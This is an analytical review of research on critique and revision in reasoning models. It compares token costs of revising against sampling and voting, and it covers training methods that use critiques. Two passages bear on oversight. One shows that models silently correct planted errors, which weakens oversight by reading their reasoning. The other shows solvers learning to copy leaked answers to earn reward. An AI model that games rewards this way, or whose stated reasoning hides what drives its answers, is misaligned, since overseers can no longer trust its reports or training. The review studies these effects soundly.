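Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also correct some errors without a separate review. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On school word problems, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases after their reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases,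 while Qwen3-4B did so in 43%.

These silent corrections make it harder to oversee a model by reading its reasoning, because a critic can correctly flag a step that the final answer did not depend on. Phan and colleagues suggest that the models detect such errors internally. They compared a model's average internal activity in runs with a silently corrected error to its average in ordinary correct runs, and called the difference a "critique vector". Adding this vector during a run made the models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

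Without a planted error, silent recovery was rare. When the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right at most about 11% of the time. As in Silver and colleagues' tests, the planted errors probably make self-correction look easier than it is. They also occur in problems the model can solve, whereas its own errors tend to occur in problems that are hard for it.

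## Revising compared with ranking and sampling again

Critiquing and revising an answer uses tokens that a developer could instead use to sample new attempts, choosing the final answer by best-of-N or majority vote. Revision is worthwhile only if it outperforms those methods with the same number of tokens.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a problem takes P = 200 tokens, a solution L = 1,000 and a critique C = 500, and the loop runs for R = 3 rounds. The solver and the critic together write 1,000 + 3 × 1,500 = 5,500 tokens, as many as five and a half fresh solutions. They also have to read. If every prompt includes all the earlier drafts and critiques, the number of tokens they read is

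(2R + 1)P + R(R + 1)L + R²C

which comes to 17,900 here. The reading grows with the square of the number of rounds, while the writing grows only in proportion to it. The number of fresh attempts that the loop should have to beat therefore depends heavily on how one prices the reading.

| What counts as cost | Loop | One fresh attempt | Attempts at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 5,500 | 1,000 | 5.5 |
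| Tokens written, plus tokens read at a fifth of the price | 9,080 | 1,040 | 8.7 |
| Tokens written and read, at the same price | 23,400 | 1,200 | 19.5 |

Researchers measure the computation these methods use in different ways. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts only the tokens a model writes. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) estimates computation and gives the tokens a model reads the same weight as those it writes. A system can avoid some of the repeated reading by storing the processed prompt between calls. If the critic is a larger model than the solver, each of its tokens also takes more computation.

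A revision loop can use fewer tokens than its maximum number of rounds suggests, because many loops stop early. In *ATLAS* (2026), the critic in a Self-Refine loop accepted the first draft on most questions, so the loop usually ended after one call for feedback. A fair comparison has to be based on the number of tokens each method actually used.

### One revision against several attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With N independent attempts and a perfect selector, which always recognises a right solution, the chance of success is

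1 − (1 − p)^N

Give the revision loop the same selector, so that the solver revises only wrong drafts. With a fix rate of g, one draft followed by a critique and a revision succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)g

If a critique is about as long as a solution, then a solution, its critique and its revision together take about as much writing as three attempts. Revision then does better than sampling again only if g is greater than 1 − (1 − p)², the chance that at least one of two fresh attempts succeeds.

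When p = 0.4, at least one of three attempts succeeds 78.4% of the time, while one attempt followed by a revision with a 40% fix rate succeeds 64% of the time. The fix rate would have to reach 64% to match three attempts. When p = 0.1, a fix rate of 19% is enough to match them.

This calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard for the solver. Suppose instead that the solver has an 80% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 40%, but three attempts succeed on 49.6% of the problems, and a revision needs a fix rate of only 16% to match them. More attempts do not help on problems that the solver cannot solve alone, but a critique could supply a missing idea.

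Few systems have a perfect selector. A majority vote picks the wrong answer whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and a revision loop with an unreliable critic makes some correct drafts wrong.

### Repairing code when the tests are exact

Programming tasks with a full set of tests come closest to having a perfect selector. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) used two collections of Python problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS. When a program failed its tests, the model read the error message, explained the failure and wrote a repair. The team compared this with sampling the same total number of programs from scratch.

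The results depended on how Olausson and colleagues divided the budget between first drafts and repairs. On APPS, when GPT-4 wrote ten initial programs and one repair for each, it solved 1.05 times as many tasks as with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs for each, it solved only 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh ones. The team suggests that a varied set of first drafts is more likely to include one close enough to a working program to repair. Counting programs ignores the length of the explanations, but the team found the same trends when they counted tokens.

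GPT-3.5 repaired programs better with explanations from GPT-4 than with its own, and at every budget these repairs also beat fresh sampling from GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that the quality of an explanation matters, since the tests and the solver stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that repair saves money, because a developer paying for GPT-4 could have it write the programs instead.

In a smaller experiment, 16 programmers explained 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4 attempted repairs with these explanations and with its own.

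| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The programmers' advantage was relatively larger on harder problems. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was rarely just copying a finished repair, although many of the explanations suggested a specific change. The team did not record how long the programmers took to give this feedback.

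### One critic, used to revise and to filter

Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, combined revision with ranking. They trained a model to predict, for each step, whether the solver could still reach the right answer in many attempts from there. The first step where the prediction turns negative is probably the first error. One model then rewrote the draft without knowing where the error was (global refinement), and another was also given its location (local refinement). A reranker chose among the draft and the two revisions. This raised a Llama 2 13B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%, and it beat both the best of three fresh samples and either kind of refinement alone. The comparison matches the number of candidate solutions but not the number of tokens, and it shows that the two kinds of revision fixed partly different errors.

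In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 70B to critique its own solutions step by step and to rewrite them from the first faulty step. Revision raised accuracy on MATH500 from 57.6% to 57.8%. With 512 samples, filtering out the solutions that the critic rejected and taking a vote over the rest raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.4%.

The token budgets were very different. The table uses the token counts that Zheng and colleagues report, except for the plain votes, where it uses estimates based on the average length of a solution.

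| Method on MATH500 | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 297 | 57.6% |
| Revision, seven rounds at most | 1,343 | 57.8% |
| Filter and vote, 8 samples | 4,446 | 61.0% |
| Vote, 96 samples | about 28,500 | 64.6% |
| Filter and vote, 96 samples | 60,907 | 66.6% |
| Vote, 512 samples | about 152,000 | 65.4% |

Filtering 96 samples with the critic beat a plain vote over 512 and used less than half the tokens, so the critic seems worth using as a filter, although the difference is only six questions out of 500. The revision loop gained 0.2 points, or one question. It took about as much compute as generating four or five fresh solutions, but the study includes no vote that small for comparison.

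Zheng and colleagues also report what happened to the flagged solutions in each round, as percentages that convert to approximate counts. On MATH500, the critic flagged about 158 wrong solutions and 70 right ones. After one round, the solver had fixed 28 of the wrong solutions and broken 49 of the right ones, so accuracy fell to 53.4%. After seven rounds, it had fixed 29 and broken 28. On GSM8K, fixes rose from 29 to 32 over the same rounds, while breaks fell from 29 to 11. The later rounds therefore mostly restored right answers that the first revision had lost, and solved few new problems.

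Another test helps show whether a written explanation adds anything to a step label. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of the model to give only labels as critiques, such as "Step 2 is incorrect". Revision raised the labels-only version's accuracy by 2.2 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on GSM8K, compared with 0.2 and 1.6 for the version that wrote out its analysis. Writing out the analysis did make the critic better at telling right solutions from wrong ones (72.2% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 63.8%), which is useful for filtering solutions. But the two versions were trained separately and started from different solving accuracies (50.4% for labels only), so their gains from revision are not strictly comparable.

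### Self-critique at equal token cost

Mirzaei ran the most careful test of self-critique at equal token use, on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. For each question, Mirzaei drew 16 independent solutions and used them to estimate how accurate a majority vote would be with any given number of tokens, so that each method could be compared with a vote that used as many tokens as it did.

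No method reliably beat the vote. The model did worse than the vote in all 18 comparisons where it inspected its own output. Ten of these differences were statistically reliable within their own setting, and two remained so after correction for all 36 comparisons in the study. With the 7B model, *Self-Refine* and a version of *Reflexion* that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote.

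The disadvantage of having the model choose among its own solutions shrank with the larger model. Mirzaei had the model write eight solutions and pick the best, then compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight. With the 1.5B model, the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two datasets. With the 7B model, it scored only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, which could be chance. The larger model was better at judging finished solutions, but rewriting them was still a poor use of its tokens.

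In its original form, *Reflexion* retries only when the model labels its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model labeled every answer right, so *Reflexion* never retried. Its score looked good for the compute used because it came from a single attempt.

Mirzaei's way of counting compute favours the revision loops because it ignores the extra text they process, and they still did worse. But the models were small and critiqued their own work without special training, so the test is weak evidence about trained critics or exact feedback. With much stronger models, Chen's step-level loop beat a five-sample vote on AIME by less than one problem.

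### Refining every solution before a vote

Bilal and colleagues conclude, contrary to Mirzaei, that using computation to refine solutions can be more effective than using it to sample more of them. Their method starts with eight independent solutions. In each of four rounds, the model continues or rewrites each solution, critiques the result, and uses the critique to correct it. A majority vote over the eight final answers determines the method's answer.

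They also ran a version without the critique, in which the model corrected its solution without being told what was wrong.

| Dataset and model | Vote over 8 solutions | Refined without critique | Refined with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
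| OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

On MATH500, the smaller model made 26.2 points of its 28.6-point gain without critique. Rewriting alone is unlikely to double the accuracy of a model whose first drafts were sound attempts, so many of those drafts may have been unfinished or in a format the grader couldn't read. The critique added 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger, or 12 and 6 questions out of 500. Bilal and colleagues take this as a sign that the critique provides useful feedback beyond the extra tokens. But the version without critique made one fewer call per round, so the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra tokens.

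The method uses far more computation than the vote it is compared with. Each refined solution takes 13 calls to the model (one for the first draft and three in each of four rounds), so the method makes 104 calls to refine eight solutions, while the vote makes eight. The computation figures that Bilal and colleagues report imply that the method used about 34 times as much computation as the vote with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 6 times as much with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, if a vote over eight solutions takes eight times as much computation as one solution. With the same computation as the method, the vote could have drawn on roughly 270 solutions with the first model and 48 with the second. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison fixes the number of initial solutions and not the computation. They also report the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but that ratio is positive whenever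 the method that uses more computation scores higher, so it cannot show that the extra computation was worthwhile.

More samples might not have closed the gap. Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions by how similar their text was and found that the average number of distinct groups on AIME 2024 rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. This measure is indirect, because solutions that look alike can still end in different answers. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that more samples would help little, since going from 96 votes to 512 added only 0.8 points on MATH500. Only a vote using the same amount of compute could settle the question.

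In each round, the team counts a recovery when the majority answer changes from wrong to right and a regression when it changes from right to wrong. They report that recoveries continued through all four rounds while regressions stayed limited. Individual solutions fared worse, and for some models, correction made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right in some rounds. These losses may not change the majority answer if they are scattered among the eight solutions. The measure for individual solutions also starts after the model has rewritten its previous solution, so it leaves out any errors that the rewriting fixed before the critique. Gains at that stage would fit the ablation, in which most of the improvement came without a critique.

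The paper's worked example shows how loosely a critique and a correction can be connected. The task is to find an angle in a triangle with AB = BC, and the correct answer is 28°. One of the eight solutions already has this answer when the critique objects to its argument in the second round. The argument is flawed, but the critique proposes the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The rewritten solution does not use this equation and keeps 28°, but it treats the angles at B and C as equal, when AB = BC makes the angles at A and C equal. Bilal and colleagues present this as the round in which self-correction rebuilt the solution on a valid basis. Another solution lost the right answer in the last round, but five others kept it, so the vote still chose 28°.

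### Correcting one step and ranking the results

*GM-PRM* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to improve the pool of solutions from which a verifier then chooses. Its critic works on mathematics problems with diagrams. For each step, it describes the purpose and checks the reading of the diagram and the logic. At the first faulty step, it stops and writes a corrected version.

With a budget of eight solutions, the procedure is as follows:

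1. The solver writes four solutions and the critic checks them.
2. If a solution has a faulty step, the solver continues from the correct steps and the critic's replacement. If it has none, the solver writes a new solution from scratch. Either way, this adds four more solutions.
3. The critic checks the new solutions. The system prefers solutions with no step judged wrong, and among these it picks the one with the highest average step score.

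Across five benchmarks and six solvers, average accuracy rose by 2.9 to 5.9 points. The baseline was the average accuracy of a single solution, which any decent selection method should beat. Zhang and colleagues also compared the system with a majority vote over eight solutions on one benchmark, WeMath, where the system scored 3.5 to 4.9 points higher with three solvers. That comparison doesn't count the computation used by the critic, which writes an analysis of every step it checks.

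To see what the corrections contributed, the team measured how often at least one of the eight solutions was right, with and without them.

| Solver | Accuracy of one solution | Accuracy of the full system | At least one of eight right: no corrections / with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 28.1% | 34.0% | 62.5% / 63.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 30.0% | 34.5% | 62.7% / 64.0% |
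| InternVL3-8B | 34.8% | 40.4% | 65.3% / 66.2% |

The corrections raised this share by only about one point. They may also have made right answers more common within the pool, which this share does not measure, but the ranking probably accounts for much of the improvement. With MiniCPM, the pool contained a right answer for 63.4% of the problems, but the system returned one for only 34.0%. A verifier that could pick the right solution would have helped much more than better corrections.

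### Where a revision pays for itself

The case for revision is stronger on hard problems. On APPS as a whole, GPT-3.5 gained little from repairing its programs, but on the competition-level problems Olausson and colleagues found gains of up to 34% over fresh sampling at the same budget. Fresh attempts at such problems seldom succeed, so even a low fix rate can beat them. Revision does not always help on hard problems, though, because faulty solutions to them are also harder for the solver to repair. Accurate feedback can make revision the better option, as in Blocksworld, where revision guided by feedback naming the first error beat even 25 fresh samples.

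Revision can also make sense when the token budget is very small. On GSM8K, Zheng and colleagues' loop raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% and used 437 tokens per problem, about as many as two and a half solutions. It used so few because the critic approved most solutions and the solver rewrote only the rest. A vote over two solutions cannot provide the same benefit, because any disagreement is a tie. Filtering eight samples before a vote reached 93.7%, but used nearly seven times as many tokens as the loop.

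Fresh attempts can finish sooner than revisions because a system can generate them all at once, while each revision has to wait for the one before. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) uses competition mathematics to test a compromise, in which the solver writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary, and writes its next solution from that. With a total of 442,000 tokens, this method scored 90.6%, and repeatedly refining a single solution scored 90.4%. But repeated refinement had to generate all its tokens in sequence, whereas the longest sequence in the parallel version was 172,000 tokens.

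The summary can also mislead the solver, a risk that independent attempts avoid. Accuracy fell when the summary drew only on incorrect drafts. It fell further for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that o3-mini was worse at recognising the errors it was given.

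## Training solvers on critique-guided revisions

The loops described so far need a critic every time the solver answers a question. A developer can instead use the critic only during training. The solver revises a wrong solution using a critique, then is trained to produce the revision from the problem alone. If this works, the solver makes fewer such mistakes without further critiques.

### From a critique to a training example

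Each training example starts as a problem, a critique of the solver's first attempt, and a revised solution. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to use these examples. Early studies dropped the critique and trained the model on the revision. Later studies kept the critique in the prompt, which teaches the model to use critiques but may also teach it to follow wrong ones.

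*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also uses the wrong attempts, pairing each with its critique-guided correction so that the solver can learn to prefer the correction. The revision has to make sense on its own if the solver is to learn from it without the critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) therefore prompts the solver to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the critique nor the earlier attempt.

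This kind of training does not require a written critique. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the solver learns to revise after receiving only a right-or-wrong signal, then learns from its own revisions to write better first drafts.

### Why not reward the step scores?

In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a solver writes n solutions to a problem, and each earns a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each reward with the group's average:

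A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n)/n

Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes a solution more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative, and applies the same A_i to every step. If all n solutions are wrong, every A_i is zero and the solver learns nothing from them. With eight attempts and a success rate of one in a thousand, this happens 99.2% of the time.

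A process reward model can give each step its own reward, so the solver can learn even from a wrong solution. But a low score only makes the faulty step less likely. It doesn't supply a better one, and if the solver almost never writes a better step, there is almost nothing to reward. A critique-guided revision adds the better step to the training data.

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this argument and add that process reward models are expensive to train. One well-known series of these models needed about three million sampled solutions. They found no good process reward model for their solver, so they did not compare their method with step rewards.

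### Critiques in a self-training loop

An earlier study, *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used the same critic at test time and in training. The team built its training data with a procedure called AutoMathCritique. They produced faulty solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems by sampling until the model failed, by making its output more random partway through a correct solution, or by asking it to insert a particular mistake. GPT-4o then critiqued each solution up to the first error. For each faulty solution, the solver tried ten revisions, and the team kept the critique only if more than 30% were correct. The final dataset had 76,321 critiques.

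The solver was a Llama 3 8B model. The table shows its accuracy after one revision and the share of its wrong solutions that the revision fixed.

| Critic | GSM8K: accuracy / fixed | MATH: accuracy / fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% / – | 17.2% / – |
| Trained critic, 8B | 63.3% / 31.0% | 24.3% / 16.2% |
| Trained critic, 70B | 76.9% / 55.3% | 33.9% / 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% / 59.7% | 40.0% / 30.9% |

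Revision guided by the 8B critic probably turned about 37% of the solver's correct MATH answers into wrong ones. Fixing 16.2% of the wrong solutions would have raised accuracy to 30.6% if the solver had kept all its correct answers, but accuracy reached only 24.3%.

Xi and colleagues also trained a solver to revise without a critique, using the same revision examples with the critiques removed. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 18.1% to 24.2%, almost exactly matching the solver that used the 8B critic. On GSM8K it reached 60.1%, 3.2 points less than with the critic. Much of the critic's apparent benefit on MATH may therefore have come from the second attempt. The critic had a clearer advantage when the team took a vote over five revised answers, where accuracy on MATH was 30.7% with the critic and 26.1% without it.

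For training, the team ran three rounds of the following procedure:

1. The solver writes several solutions to each training problem, and an answer key identifies the right ones.
2. The critic critiques the wrong solutions, and the solver revises them.
3. The solver trains on the right first drafts and the right revisions.

Ordinary self-training, which omits the second step, collects many solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones. Critiques help produce more solutions to hard problems, and the answer key prevents a critique that wrongly flags an error from spoiling a correct solution.

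| Training | GSM8K: no critic / critic at test time | MATH: no critic / critic at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 54.8% / 63.3% | 17.2% / 24.3% |
| Self-training | 64.6% / 70.2% | 20.2% / 27.0% |
| Self-training with critiques | 75.5% / 75.8% | 31.3% / 31.4% |

Using critiques during training added about 11 points on both GSM8K and MATH. Once the solver had been trained this way, critiques at test time added almost nothing when it gave a single answer. Xi and colleagues suggest that the solver had already learned what it could from the critic. The remaining errors may also have been too hard for this critic, in which case a better one might still have helped. Test-time critiques did improve votes over five answers, by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH.

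Part of the training gain comes from the extra critiques and revisions the method used on hard problems. Without them, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 70.1% on GSM8K and from 31.3% to 27.9% on MATH. No run put the same effort into fresh attempts for comparison. The critic had also learned from GPT-4o, so some of GPT-4o's knowledge may have reached the solver through the critiques.

### Replacing one step

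Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois wanted a solver to correct itself without a stronger model. Their method, intervention training (InT), gives the solver its own wrong solution and a reference solution. The solver compares the two, finds its first error and writes one replacement step. It then keeps the correct steps before the error, adds the replacement and continues from there.

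They tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 334 olympiad-level problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Each row below gives the results of 32 new attempts per problem.

| What the solver started from | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.073% |
| The same steps and the original error | 29 | 0.071% |
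| The same steps and a replacement, written without the reference | 47 | 0.171% |
| The same steps and a replacement, written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

On these problems, going back to just before the error was no better than starting again. Knowing the error's location didn't help because the solver could hardly ever write the right step itself. The small model may also have misplaced some errors. A replacement step made a large difference only when the solver had seen a reference solution. The team discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but the others could still contain a key idea from the reference.

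A test on 235 problems compared training on different parts of the corrected solution. Training on the correct steps and the replacement let the solver solve 202 of the problems at least once. Leaving out the correct steps reduced this to 162, and adding the continuation after the replacement reduced it to 111. Yang and colleagues suspected that copying a complete solution would narrow the range of continuations the solver later explores.

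The researchers collected replacements for 1,076 problems, briefly trained the solver on them, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Other versions started from reference solutions or from complete rewrites that the solver produced while seeing the reference solution. The last column is an unweighted average over four tests, two of which count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

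| Training | IMO-AnswerBench (40 problems) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) only | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Reference solutions, then RL | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| Complete rewrites, then RL | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| Replacement steps, then RL | 25.6% | 34.9% |

InT outperforms plain reinforcement learning by 3.0 points. Yang and colleagues report an average lead of 5.5 points, but their average includes the score on the training problems. They also highlight a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but reinforcement learning alone accounts for 11.8 of those points.

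Training the solver on complete rewrites before reinforcement learning gave worse results than no preparation. One likely reason is that the rewrites contain much text the solver would not have written, and training on it made the solver's output more random. By contrast, a replacement step is usually under 200 tokens in a solution of about 7,000, so nearly all the training text is in the solver's own style.

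### A teacher that follows the solver's mistakes

On-policy distillation avoids unfamiliar text altogether. The solver writes a solution, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The training signal for token t is

A_t = log(teacher's probability of token t) − log(solver's probability of token t)

When the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the solver does, training raises the solver's probability for that token. The method assumes that the teacher can continue well from any point the solver reaches.

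*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this assumption and proposes a fix called CriticOPD. The team took solutions by the solver, Qwen3-1.7B, cut them at eight points between the start and about seven-eighths of the way through, and had the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, finish each partial solution 16 times. When the original solution was correct, the teacher reached the right answer at least 93% of the time from every cut.

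Continuing from the solver's wrong solutions made the teacher less accurate. On 85 problems that the teacher could usually solve, its accuracy fell from 0.82 when it started from the problem to 0.29 when it continued from the last cut in a wrong solution. The share of its continuations that ended in the solver's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. About a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher would rarely have recovered.

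The teacher could still find errors in solutions it failed to correct. When the team asked it to list the errors in the same partial solutions, between 73% and 81% of the steps it flagged were valid flags, whether or not it could finish the solution correctly. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged the flags given the correct answer, and counted a flag as valid even if the step only repeated or built on an earlier error. The test did not measure how many errors the teacher missed.

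### How CriticOPD works

CriticOPD turns these critiques into training data:

1. The solver writes a solution. If the answer is right, ordinary distillation follows.
2. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the solution with the right answer in view. It lists every error it finds, quotes the faulty sentence, and explains what to do instead.
3. A program cuts the solution after the paragraph with the last listed error. The earlier errors stay in.
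4. The solver reads the critique and continues from the cut.
5. The teacher scores the new text with the critique in view, and the solver trains on it without the critique.

If x is the problem, c the critique and τ the position of the cut, the loss for a rewritten solution is

L = Σ_{t ≥ τ} KL( solver(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ teacher(· | x, earlier tokens, c) )

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The sum starts at the cut, so the solver does not train on its old errors. It learns to do what the teacher would do if given information about those errors. The update only approximates the gradient of this loss, because the solver generated the new text with the critique in its context.

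The critique changes the signal considerably. The team compared short continuations that corrected an error with ones that carried it forward. The teacher's scores were higher for the correction by 0.24 per token without a critique and by 1.47 with one. When the teacher continued from three-quarters of the way through the text after the cut, it succeeded 14% of the time on the original solutions and 67% on the rewritten ones. That comparison probably overstates the critique's benefit, because the standard message ends with the right answer, which the program adds even though the critic is told not to reveal it.

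Qwen3-1.7B averaged 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 50.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation, and 54.7% after CriticOPD. Critique and rewriting raised the average by 4.57 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.06 points for Qwen3-0.6B. These are averages over three training runs. A rival method, in which the teacher briefly takes over the writing, came within 1.0 point of CriticOPD on the larger model and 0.8 points on the smaller one.

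CriticOPD also made the solver's answers almost twice as long, averaging 10,200 tokens against 5,300. When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, CriticOPD did worse than ordinary distillation.

### What the explanation adds in training

The team varied the message that the solver and the teacher received about the wrong solution. Each figure comes from one training run with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Message | Average accuracy |
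|---|---|
| Critique and right answer | 54.57% |
| Critique only | 53.72% |
| "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." | 53.11% |
| Right answer only | 48.67% |
| No rewriting (ordinary distillation) | 50.18% |

Removing the answer lowers the score by 0.85 points, while removing the critique and keeping the answer lowers it by 5.90. The generic message, which contains neither, lowers it by only 1.46, so the large loss must come from giving the answer by itself, not from losing the critique. When given only the answer, the solver can end with it without working it out, and training teaches it to do the same. Answer leakage is therefore worse in training than at test time, where a copied answer at least counts as correct.

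The fairest test of the critic's explanations compares the critique without the answer to the generic message, which differ by 0.61 points. According to the appendix of *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, all the variants use the same critic, and the generic variant replaces the feedback text. The program therefore almost certainly still cut the solution after the last error. If so, both versions used the critic's error location, but only one used its explanations and suggested fixes. The team treats differences below about 0.5 points as comparable to the variation between runs, and 0.61 is only slightly above that threshold.

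Over three runs, the generic message scored 1.78 points below the full method, but the full method includes the answer. If including the answer again adds about 0.85 points, that leaves roughly 0.9 for the critique. Even that advantage depends on long responses. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the generic message scored 50.9% and the full method 50.3%.

The generic message achieved about four-fifths of the gain that the critique achieved without the answer. A developer with reliable step scores could probably get a similar gain by cutting the solution at a low-scoring step and asking the solver to redo its reasoning. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the location of the cut, because no run cut the solutions at random.

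Cutting the draft at the first error also gave lower accuracy. The solver reached 51.6% when the message covered only the first listed error and it rewrote from there, compared with 53.7% when the message covered all the listed errors. In a revision loop, the solver should usually discard everything after the first error, but in training, it can learn to recover from errors by continuing from a draft that contains several. The difference could also come from the extra feedback, since the message and the cut changed together.

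### Critique-GRPO

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) adds critiques to reinforcement learning and does not use a teacher's token scores. The solver writes several solutions, revises them using critiques, and trains on both the drafts and the revisions according to their rewards. The 2026 conference version, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, presents this as a way past the plateaus solvers reach when trained on numerical rewards alone.

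*Critique-GRPO* reports that when a Qwen2.5-7B model already trained with reinforcement learning revised its answers, about 2% of the revisions succeeded after a bare verdict and 36% after a step-by-step critique. Adding the right answer to the verdict left the figure at 2%. The model could have copied that answer, so this result suggests that it made little use of the shorter messages. The difference may therefore be due more to the format of the feedback than to the information in it.

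Critique-GRPO did badly as a baseline for CriticOPD. Training with it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 34.1% to 31.9%, whereas plain GRPO raised it to 45.4%. Qwen3-0.6B also ended below its starting score, and a 7B OLMo model gained 0.7 points, compared with 4.5 from plain GRPO.

The setup may explain Critique-GRPO's poor results in CriticOPD. CriticOPD used the official implementation, but its critiques ended with the right answer, and the reward depended only on the final answer. A solver could therefore earn the reward by copying the answer from the critique. Copying also seems to have caused the 5.90-point loss in the other experiment. The results are good evidence that training on critique-guided revisions can go wrong, but weaker evidence against Critique-GRPO in its original form.

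### Critiques inside the solution

A solver can also learn to write critiques as it works. Xi and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 examples that included step critiques and corrections within the reasoning. The model scored 24.9% on MATH, compared with 21.1% for a model that corrected its finished solutions and 27.2% for a solver with a separate critic.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, developed the idea with reinforcement learning. Their 1.5B model follows each reasoning step with a short justification and a label, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. They first train the model to imitate critiques by GPT-5, then reward it for reaching the right final answer, labeling that answer correctly, and keeping to the format. They also use the model's own step labels as rewards for its reasoning, which combines written critiques with a form of step score.

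Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 49.6% after training. The trained model still scored 48.3% when it left out the critiques, so writing them out added only 1.3 points and required generating more text. Using the step labels as rewards added 1.2 points. No run used ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques, so it isn't clear whether learning to critique improved the model's reasoning at all.

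The critiques were unreliable. According to GPT-5, the trained model recognised 58% of the wrong steps in its solutions to AIME 2024 and 53% on AMC 2023, compared with 10–15% after imitation alone. But the share of wrong final answers it recognised fell from 98% to 65% during the same training.

In the main example in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the model criticizes a correct step. The problem involves two numbers, x and y, both greater than 1. The model writes that certain logarithms are positive, then objects in its critique that the sign of log_y(x) depends on x and y. That logarithm is always positive when both numbers are greater than 1. The model still reaches the right answer, 25.

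## Proof-writing systems that check and revise

A proof-writing system needs a verifier that checks the whole argument. Systems that solve problems with numerical answers can sample many solutions and pick the most common answer, but a proof has no short answer to count, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common. If no draft is sound, a proof-writing system has to repair one or write another. Since 2025, several teams have built such systems around a loop of critique and revision.

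Reports on these systems show that a loop of checking and revising can work inside a strong system on hard problems. They are much weaker evidence that the critique itself helps, because a system with such a loop usually also produces longer reasoning, makes more attempts, and uses the verifier to choose among them.

### Errors and gaps

A step in a calculation is either right or wrong, but a step in a proof can also be true and unproven. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes an early system of this type, in which Huang and Yang gave the verifier separate instructions for the two kinds of fault.

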